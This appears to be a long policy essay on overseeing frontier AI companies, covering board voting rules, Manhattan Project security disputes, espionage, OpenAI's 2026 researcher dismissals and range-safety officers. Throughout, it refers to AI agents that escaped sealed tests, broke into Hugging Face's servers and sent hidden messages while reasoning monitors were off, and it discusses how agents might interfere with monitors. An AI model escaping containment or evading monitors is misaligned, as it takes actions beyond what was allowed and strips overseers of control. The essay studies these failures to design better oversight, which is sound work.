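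If the board doesn't answer a request to take one of the dangerous steps on the list, that should count as a refusal. To keep delays tolerable, a company could set a deadline for the board's answer and name deputies to vote when members are away. Otherwise the project team will have a good excuse for going around the board. Approval should also require a majority of all members, not just those present, so that a team can't win a vote by calling a meeting when the doubters are absent.

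Someone can usually overrule a board by changing its powers or its members. The OpenAI Foundation must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up control of the company. These terms make it harder to weaken the committee quietly, and the state can sue OpenAI over a breach, but they don't let the attorney general cancel a launch. Anthropic's trust is less protected, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

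### Members and recorded refusals

| Body | Known members | Recorded use of the power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's framework does not name them | None known, and it can only advise |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano since September 2026, and three company directors as of November 2025, including the retired general Paul Nakasone | Two formal requests to delay models |
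| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, appointed in October 2024 | None known |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Recent appointees include Richard Fontaine (2025) and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2026) | None, since it does not vote on models |
| Google DeepMind councils | Senior staff, with Shane Legg leading the council on advanced AI | None known |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Representatives of both companies | None known |

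When Fortune (2025) asked Kolter whether his committee had ever had to stop or change a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back.

These delays are the best evidence that any of these bodies has used its power. They also partly answer a complaint by Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more optimistic, and told LAist that the agreement gave the committee a "pretty active role". But an outsider can't tell from two delays of unnamed models, for undisclosed reasons,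 whether the committee would refuse a project that the company badly wanted. OpenAI could publish the dates of the delays and the reasons for them after each launch without revealing much that a competitor could use.

A more basic problem for the Deployment Safety Board was that Microsoft, one of its two owners, gave some Bing users in India a version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the episode at Musk's trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to "set strong precedents" for more powerful ones. A technical lock could have enforced the review requirement better, for example by keeping the model off Microsoft's public servers until the board had signed an approval.

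### November 2023

OpenAI's board had already found that its formal powers guaranteed little. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Formally, they had the final say, because the board belonged to the non-profit and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on it.

The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

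Although the directors could dismiss one man, they could not make the staff stay without him. Any board faces a similar limit, since its orders take effect only if engineers, managers and funders carry them out. The limit is especially severe at an AI company, because a rival can hire most of the people who know how to build the product.

However, November 2023 was a poor test of whether a board can refuse a dangerous project, because the directors were deciding who should be chief executive. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that they had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about the safety of its products or the pace of development. The staff may also have been right that the dismissal was a mistake, in which case their revolt corrected it. Delaying one model for a month is much easier to defend than removing a popular leader, and Kolter's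 testimony that nobody resisted his committee's requests is consistent with this.

The former directors also describe a problem with information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Courthouse News reported that former directors and a former employee testified at the 2026 trial that they had raised concerns about those processes. The Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses on one day of the trial, including a director who had voted for the dismissal, each suggested that OpenAI was failing its mission. Musk, who owns a competing company, had called them to support his case, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

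A board that expects resistance can agree with staff beforehand on the conditions for refusal, and publish its reasons when it refuses. In 2023 the directors gave staff almost no explanation, so employees couldn't assess the decision when they had to choose between supporting it and supporting a leader they knew.

### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed an older remedy for boards that depend on managers for their information. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model that banks and other large companies use to divide up responsibility for risk:

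- The researchers and product teams are the first line. They create the risk and run the everyday controls on it.
- Specialists in risk, security and compliance form the second line. They set rules for the teams and challenge their judgements.
- Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether everyone else's controls work, and they report to the board of directors, so the chief executive cannot edit what the board hears.

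In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that internal auditors could expose risks that everybody assumes someone else is handling, give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

Internal auditors probably would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because they inspect controls periodically and don't answer alerts, but they might have prevented it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on the July tests. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing the company's monitoring policy with a list of the jobs actually running. An auditor could also have traced what happened to the observation one team made in May.

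The same work would help the Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff. Schuett warns that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to spot bad practices. Few people can both audit a company and understand how an AI agent escapes from a test environment. Banks have used the three lines of defense for years and have still had expensive scandals, so a company should not count the structure itself as evidence of safety.

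### How many votes to require

Suppose that a board has five members, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous project. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. A majority passes the project if three, four or five of them are wrong:

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Suppose each of a board's five members independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a project that should be stopped. If a majority decides, the project goes ahead with a probability of about 0.9 per cent. If approval must be unanimous, all five must be wrong, and the probability falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. If any one member may proceed alone, all five must be right to stop the project, so the probability that it goes ahead rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

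Requiring unanimous approval also makes the board more likely to block a safe project. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing one, adding members raises the chance that at least one of them will refuse.

| Votes needed to proceed | Chance that a dangerous project passes | Chance that the board blocks a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
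| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

To choose between these rules, a company has to compare the harm of passing a dangerous project with the harm of blocking a safe one. If 100 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous, requiring four votes instead of three stops about 0.8 more dangerous projects and blocks about 66 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if passing a dangerous project is at least 81 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring a fifth vote stops another 0.045 dangerous projects and blocks 295 more safe ones, so passing a dangerous project would have to be more than 6,500 times as bad.

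For a project that could cause a catastrophe, 6,500 may not be too high. OpenAI's September proposal is similarly strict, since it would let any one of several senior people veto a training run. A refusal also does less harm if the team can come back with better evidence. For most projects a board reviews, though, four votes out of five seems better, because a board that blocks two safe projects in every five will soon lose the staff's support.

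All these figures assume that members make mistakes independently, which is rare on real boards because members usually read the same report from the same project team. Suppose that each member still wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous projects, but that half of those mistakes happen because the shared report leaves out something vital and every member is misled together. A board that needs a unanimous vote to approve a project then passes 5 per cent of dangerous projects, 5,000 times as many as before. A board that decides by majority passes about 5.1 per cent, so the voting rule makes almost no difference.

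Giving members separate sources of information would help more than adding voting members. One member could interview the people who ran the tests while another reads the raw incident records, and each could write down a verdict before hearing from the others.

### When one company can go ahead alone

Separate companies are like the board whose members can each act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic person effectively decides, and that person's judgement is often mistaken. The problem grows with the number of people. If each company independently has the same 10 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 41 per cent with five companies to 65 per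 cent with ten.

Bostrom and his colleagues propose that people in this situation should give weight to the others' judgement before acting, even when they are confident in their own. For an AI company, that would mean treating a rival's refusal to build something as evidence that it is dangerous. But companies keep their refusals secret, as Kolter's committee does, so rivals cannot learn from them. Companies also compete, so one can see another's caution as an opportunity to get ahead.

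Good boards reduce the risk that at least one company will proceed with a dangerous project, but they don't remove it. Suppose five companies each leave the decision to a single executive who has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving such a project. The chance that at least one company proceeds is then 41 per cent. If each company instead had a five-member board that voted by majority, and the members had the same error rate but judged independently, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If one of the five companies still left the decision to a single executive, the chance would be about 13 per cent.

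## Dividing authority between the scientific lead and the security director

A board member who wants to know more than the project team's report contains will soon have to deal with the scientific lead and the security director. The security director decides who may join the project, what they may see and whom they may talk to. The scientific lead can keep bad news from the board by leaving it out of a report, and the security director can do so by restricting who may know it.

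The scientific lead and the security director depend on each other. The director can't contain a model unless scientists explain honestly what it can do, and the lead gains little from a discovery that a rival steals a month later. But they disagree about hiring, because the lead wants talented people at once and the director wants time to check them. They disagree about compartmentalisation, because scientists catch one another's mistakes by talking, but every conversation gives a spy another chance to learn something. They also disagree about contact with outsiders, which brings advice and independent checks but can expose secrets. Dissent is probably the hardest of the four disagreements, because a scientist who thinks the project is dangerous may want to warn someone outside it, and that can look like a leak to a security officer.

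Physicists and army officers fought over all of this in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### Groves's order clearing Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, picked Robert Oppenheimer to direct the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1942. Army security officers had reasons to object, because Oppenheimer's wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes connected with it. On 29 June 1943 Boris Pash, who ran army counter-intelligence on the West Coast, recommended removing Oppenheimer.

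Groves overruled the objection. On 20 July he ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer "without delay", regardless of the information they had about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". The army kept watching him, opening his mail and listening to his telephone calls.

The officers' worries soon looked better founded. In August Oppenheimer told them that somebody had been seeking information for the Soviet Union, but he invented part of the story to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had raised the idea with him months earlier. He named Chevalier only in December, after Groves ordered him to. Peer de Silva, who became the security officer at Los Alamos, thought Oppenheimer must be either childishly naive or disloyal. John Lansdale, who ran security for the whole project, questioned him at length and decided he was loyal. Nobody has produced good evidence that he passed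 secrets to anyone.

Groves was senior to both sides, knew what was in the file, and put his decision in writing under his own name. He also compromised by clearing Oppenheimer but keeping him under watch. However, Groves was responsible for delivering the bomb, so he had the same interest in the outcome as Oppenheimer, and an official in that position can justify clearing almost anyone by calling them essential.

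### Open discussion inside the fence

Groves later called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security", and he wanted it at Los Alamos too. Oppenheimer thought the laboratory could not solve its problems under compartmentalisation. In February 1943 Groves and James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, set out the division of authority in a letter. Oppenheimer would direct the scientific work and be responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff. A military commander would run the site and its guards and report separately to Groves.

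The compromise allowed fairly open discussion inside the laboratory but strictly controlled communication with the outside. Scientists with the right badge could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. In return, the army censored mail, limited travel and controlled what Los Alamos could tell the project's other sites.

This arrangement proved useful in July 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from the project's reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks around implosion, a design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Many things made that possible, but it must have helped that so many of the staff already knew about the implosion work.

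### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, was among those who benefited from the openness. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, came to America with a group of British scientists and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. Groves had accepted Britain's word that its scientists were reliable. British security officers had a pre-war German report that Fuchs was a communist, but they had discounted it, partly because it came from the Nazis. Fuchs gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and confessed in 1950.

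Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Stricter compartmentalisation would have reduced what Fuchs could give away, though perhaps not by much, because he worked on implosion and needed to know about it. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos with far narrower access, also gave the Soviet Union sketches of parts he had helped make.

The security officers spent their effort on Oppenheimer, whose past was easy to find, and missed Fuchs. This was partly bad luck, but when spies are rare, a background check will also flag far more loyal people than spies. Suppose a project has 3,000 staff, three of whom are spies, and a background check flags 70 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of loyal people. It will flag about two spies and 150 loyal staff, and one spy will probably pass. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at somebody but a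 very poor reason to dismiss them.

### The 1954 hearing

Oppenheimer's security file was used against him after the war. By 1953 he was an influential government adviser and had angered powerful people by opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That December Kenneth Nichols, once Groves's deputy and now general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent him a list of charges. Many of them concerned associations that Groves had known about in 1943.

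A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. The members agreed that he was loyal but recommended by 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the recommendation by 4 to 1 on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract ran out. Ward Evans, a chemist and the board's only scientist, dissented, as did Henry Smyth, a physicist and the commission's only scientist.

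The commission's majority relied heavily on the Chevalier story, and it is fair to hold lying to security officers in wartime against someone. But the procedure was unfair, because the commission's lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with those lawyers. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision because of flaws like these.

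Officials reached opposite decisions eleven years apart on much of the same evidence. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as it stood in 1954. The law had become stricter, but the government also no longer needed Oppenheimer, and some officials wanted him gone. An institution can use a security file to remove an awkward adviser without having to show that his advice is wrong.

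### Wet uranium at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the project's workers separated the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs, but few knew what it was for. In 1944 Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw men moving large containers of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would.

This could have killed them, because enough purified uranium in one place starts a chain reaction that gives off a deadly burst of radiation. The plant's managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and kept well below that amount. But nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount is dangerous in solution than as dry metal.

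Oppenheimer sent the young physicist Richard Feynman to explain. By Feynman's account, an officer at first refused to let him reveal how the reaction worked. Feynman replied, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were fully informed. The colonel in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman was a famous storyteller and may have embellished the dialogue, which he recounted decades later, but the hazard was real and the plant changed its methods.

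Oppenheimer made the officer choose between releasing the information and taking responsibility for the danger. A scientific lead can still use that tactic, but it works only if someone has already noticed the hazard, as Segrè did on a visit.

Suppose each person with access to a piece of information has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it and a one in 200 chance of recognising a danger it reveals. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ and the chance that at least one person spots the danger is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. These are 3 per cent and 14 per cent if 30 people have access, and 63 per cent and 99 per cent if 1,000 do. Each extra person therefore adds risk, as the security director argues, but a small group is likely to miss the danger, as the scientific lead argues.

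The solution is to restrict some kinds of secret information less than others. The Oak Ridge workers needed to know some neutron physics but not the design of the bomb. Similarly, OpenAI's July responders could have learned about the agents' message traffic in May without learning how the models worked inside. Facts about what has gone wrong are usually among the most useful for safety and the least useful to a competitor, so they should circulate more widely than designs.

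### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the summer of 1945, some of the project's scientists objected to how the government might use the bomb. A committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating it to other countries on uninhabited ground before using it against Japan, and warned of a nuclear arms race. Franck took the committee's report to Washington in June, but he could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and had to leave it with an official. Stimson may never have read it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, attached a note pointing out that the report had neglected the lives the bomb might save.

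The people who had made the best case for a demonstration were not present when four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, considered the idea. The four advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, who had helped to persuade the government to start the project, then wrote a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, and to weigh the moral responsibility first. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which led to Groves. Groves had wanted to intern Szilard as an enemy alien in 1942, but Stimson had refused. Groves held the petition until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. There is no sign that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Edward Teller said that Oppenheimer had also talked him out of circulating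 it at Los Alamos.

The petition probably would not have changed Truman's decision even if it had reached him, because his senior advisers had already settled on using the bomb. The scientific director and the general in charge of secrecy agreed about the petition, though they had disagreed about a great deal else. A dissenter who can appeal only to one or the other of these offices will fail when both want the project to succeed.

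### Beria above Kurchatov

The Soviet Union put Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of its bomb project, under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. Beria chaired the committee in charge of the bomb from August 1945, and he controlled the money, the prison labour and the intelligence from spies such as Fuchs. Kurchatov could use this intelligence but could not explain it to most of his colleagues.

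The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa sat on the committee at first. He complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, and asked to leave. Stalin agreed, and Kapitsa lost his institute the next year.

The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after the committee was formed, which shows that good physics is possible under security control. But that control made the physicists more cautious about design and more willing to endanger people. Beria had them copy the American bomb first, although they had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. When the country's first plutonium reactor broke down in early 1949, staff recovered its radioactive fuel for reuse to avoid a long delay. Kurchatov helped sort the fuel and received a dangerous dose of radiation.

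Like Beria, Groves had authority over both his scientists and his security officers. But his subordinates could argue with him far more safely than Beria's could, and Oppenheimer got his colloquium by doing so.

### Espionage against AI companies

Espionage is a real threat to AI companies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while working for two Chinese companies. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) recounts the allegations that Ding copied files into a notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, and that a colleague swiped his badge at the office so that he would seem to be in California when he was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

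Later that year, on 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, and the Justice Department charged him, alleging that he planted the device, according to Reuters' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

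NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that former employees were not surprised. Since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, staff had been telling executives and directors that foreign governments could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. In August, one of its executives moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

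OpenAI had also put release dates ahead of security before the July attack. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed this warning to top executives months earlier. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. A security director with the authority to delay those tests would have been useful.

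RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known scale for this kind of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
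| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 experts, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought no company could yet reach the highest security level, and that none could reach it without government help. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up programmes to catch disloyal staff.

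Some of these measures also help to contain the AI. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and its outgoing connection is capped at 10 megabits a second, a spy or the model itself would need more than 18 days to copy them out. Such a cap would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents can break into another company's servers while sending very little data. RAND's levels protect the weights, but a company's research methods are partly in its employees' heads, and a network limit can't stop employees from describing them to others. That is why leak investigations end up looking at people's conversations.

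### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the day after OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room, it dismissed three safety researchers. No public evidence links the two events, though the company was probably worried about leaks after the discovery.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' written reasoning open to human inspection, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had warned against new designs in which models would do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's staff had used the models' written reasoning to work out what the agents did in July.

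On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team tried to find the source. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. The team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team said it suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR read the agents' records, and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

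OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement denying that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

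Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by people who support AI whistleblowers). In their open letter, the three researchers said they had coordinated with directors and senior executives when dealing with outsiders (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

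| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Violations of policy on sensitive information | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their work on safety | OpenAI has not published a specific violation |
| Contact with outsiders | Staff may work with safety organisations, but Signal was not an approved channel | Korbak was doing his job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR |
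| Disappearing messages | One reason among others | A basic security practice in the industry | Some of the three used them, and nobody else can now check what they contained |
| An executive's email | No objection to the access itself | Wang was told that this was the reason, and says she opened an email by mistake and reported it | OpenAI has not said what it did object to |
| The leak to The Information | Investigators suspected a leak through Greenblatt | All three deny leaking, as does Greenblatt | Nobody has publicly identified the source |

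Nobody outside OpenAI can say who is right. The company may have strong evidence that it can't publish without exposing more secrets or discussing its employees' private affairs. Disappearing messages hurt both sides, because they leave no record to show whether a conversation was innocent. But OpenAI dismissed three people who were arguing with its leaders about how readable its models should be, and it gave them no written reasons. That combination is bad even if every accusation is true, because colleagues can't tell which conduct to avoid.

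Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but at least some of them have probably become more careful. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, which has not happened. thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised.

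In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He had also written a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. If it's accurate, a company can mistake a complaint about weak security for disloyalty as easily as it can a complaint about dangerous models.

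### Rules both offices could accept

Neither the scientific lead nor the security director should report to the other. Los Alamos had separate reporting lines, but both led to Groves, who was responsible for delivering the bomb. In a company, both officers usually report to the chief executive, who likewise has a product to deliver, so each also needs the right to go directly to the oversight board. Neither should be able to set the other's pay or dismiss the other.

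The two offices can then divide the decisions they fight over most.

| Decision | Who decides first | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for a sensitive post | The scientific lead chooses, and the security director may refuse | The security director gives reasons, and the lead may appeal |
| Access to weights and designs | The security director | The lead may appeal if people cannot do their work safely |
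| Access to alerts and incident records | Open to everyone responsible for containment | The security director may remove design secrets but not the fact of an incident |
| Conversations with approved evaluators | The employee, within a written list of topics | The security director may change the list for the future but not retrospectively |
| A suspected leak | The security director may suspend access at once | Dismissal needs a decision from outside both offices |

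The written list would settle much of the dispute between OpenAI and its former researchers. Anthropic has made a start by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the internal design of its models. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules of this kind. The company should also provide a recorded channel for these conversations and ban the use of private apps for them. Honest employees could then prove what they had said, and a spy would find it harder to pass off a leak as a safety discussion.

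Anyone who wants to report a danger needs a route that neither the scientific lead nor the security director controls. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, asked for anonymous ways to reach company boards, regulators and others. NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, meets part of this request. It requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel, and protects those staff if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. It doesn't protect conversations with outside evaluators such as METR, so a company that wants its staff to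 have those conversations has to provide the protection itself.

An employee's protection should depend on what they disclose and to whom. Employees should be protected if they tell an approved evaluator that agents have escaped, even if this embarrasses the company, but not if they send the evaluator a model's design, however good their motive.

Appeals should go to a member of the oversight board who has no responsibility for delivering the product and who can read the whole security file. The usual objection to letting an employee answer a charge is that the evidence is secret, but the 1954 hearing shows how badly a hearing based on secret evidence can go. The board member could appoint an adviser who is cleared to see the file and can argue the employee's side without disclosing the secrets. The appeal should have a deadline of perhaps ten working days, because Groves made Szilard's petition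 useless by holding on to it for about a week. The employee would stay on full pay until the decision, with no access to sensitive systems.

In September OpenAI could have cut off the three researchers' access on the day it became suspicious, which would have protected its secrets as effectively as firing them. If its evidence is as strong as it says, an appeal would have cost about two weeks' salary for three people and given their colleagues better reason to believe the result.

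## Giving military and intelligence officers a defined role

Many of the people best qualified to guard an AI project, or to sit on the board that oversees its guards, learned their work in the armed forces or the intelligence services. They are used to keeping secrets, following written orders and dealing with hostile governments. But they or their former colleagues may also want the system the company is building. Whether an officer makes a project safer depends mostly on which job the company or government gives them.

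### Six jobs an officer can hold

| Role | What the officer does | Can also be | Should not also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project head | Delivers the system on time | Customer | Anyone who checks the project |
| Customer | Says what the forces need and pays for it | Project head | Reviewer, board member or holder of stop authority |
| Guard | Protects secrets and contains the system | Holder of stop authority | Project head or board member |
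| Reviewer | Examines the evidence before the next stage | Holder of stop authority | Project head or customer |
| Board member | Votes to approve or refuse | Reviewer | Project head, customer or guard |
| Holder of stop authority | Halts work at once | Guard or reviewer | Project head or customer |

The same person can be project head and customer with little conflict, because both want the system finished. Whoever guards the system is well placed to hold the authority to stop it, because the person watching the alerts can act on them fastest. Combining roles is dangerous when someone who wants the system also controls a check on it, as when Groves headed the bomb project and could overrule its security officers.

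Whole agencies can combine roles too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, and other departments to help secure AI companies, which may include vetting staff and protecting data centres. The memorandum also gives the NSA a part in writing test methods for AI used in national security. The NSA is also a customer of Anthropic. It knows a great deal about foreign hackers, so a company would be foolish to refuse its help with security, but officials who want to use a model shouldn't also judge whether it is safe enough.

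### The officer who can destroy a rocket

Rocket launches provide the strongest case for giving an officer the authority to stop a project. The US Space Force runs the launch range at Cape Canaveral, Florida, which companies and space agencies use. A range safety officer tracks each rocket and can order it destroyed. The officer answers to the range, and the people running the mission cannot overrule the decision.

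Before a launch, safety analysts work out where debris would fall if the rocket failed at any moment of the flight. They draw limits on a map to protect people on the ground. During the flight, computers keep recalculating where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped. If that point is about to cross a limit, the officer sends a radio command that shuts down the engines or sets off explosives on the rocket.

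The space shuttle carried such explosives even though it had a crew. When Challenger broke up in 1986, its two boosters flew on, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. The officer could act without convincing anyone, whereas the engineers who had opposed the launch the night before had needed to convince two sets of managers.

The range can also stop a launch before lift-off. In October 2014 a sailboat in the danger zone delayed the launch of an Antares rocket from Wallops Island, Virginia, by a day. The next evening the rocket failed seconds after launching, and the range safety officer sent the destruct command just before impact.

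Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets have carried a computer that automatically destroys the rocket if it exceeds limits the safety staff approved beforehand. This suggests that the safety officer does the most important work before launch, by setting the limits and refusing to let a rocket fly without a working destruct system.

American rules limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per commercial launch, or one in 10,000 launches. Suppose that one rocket in 20 strays, and that a stray rocket would injure or kill 0.1 people on average if nobody stopped it. The expected number of casualties per launch is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is 50 times the limit. If a destruct system works 999 times out of 1,000, the number falls to 0.000005, one-twentieth of the limit.

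The mechanism for carrying out a decision also has to work. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system ordered the rocket's destruction, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break apart.

### What an AI company would need to copy this

A rocket has a position and obeys known physics, so analysts can say in advance which paths are dangerous. An AI company can define only some of its limits as clearly. For example, it could have a rule to stop a sealed test if an agent reaches the internet, which would have given an officer grounds to stop OpenAI's tests on 8 July. It is much harder to write a rule that someone can apply in 30 seconds for when a model has become better at hiding its intentions.

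The range also has its own tracking equipment. An officer at an AI company would probably have to rely on records and monitors built by the company's engineers, and an AI agent might interfere with them. The officer could still insist that no run starts unless the monitoring works, just as no rocket flies without tracking. That rule would have delayed the July tests, because the monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests.

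Cutting the power or the network stops an AI only while it is on computers the officer controls. It does not affect code that agents have already left on someone else's servers. If the monitors notice nine escapes in ten and the officer acts in time in half of those cases, the officer would prevent 45 per cent of the harm, compared with 99.9 per cent for the destruct system in the rocket example.

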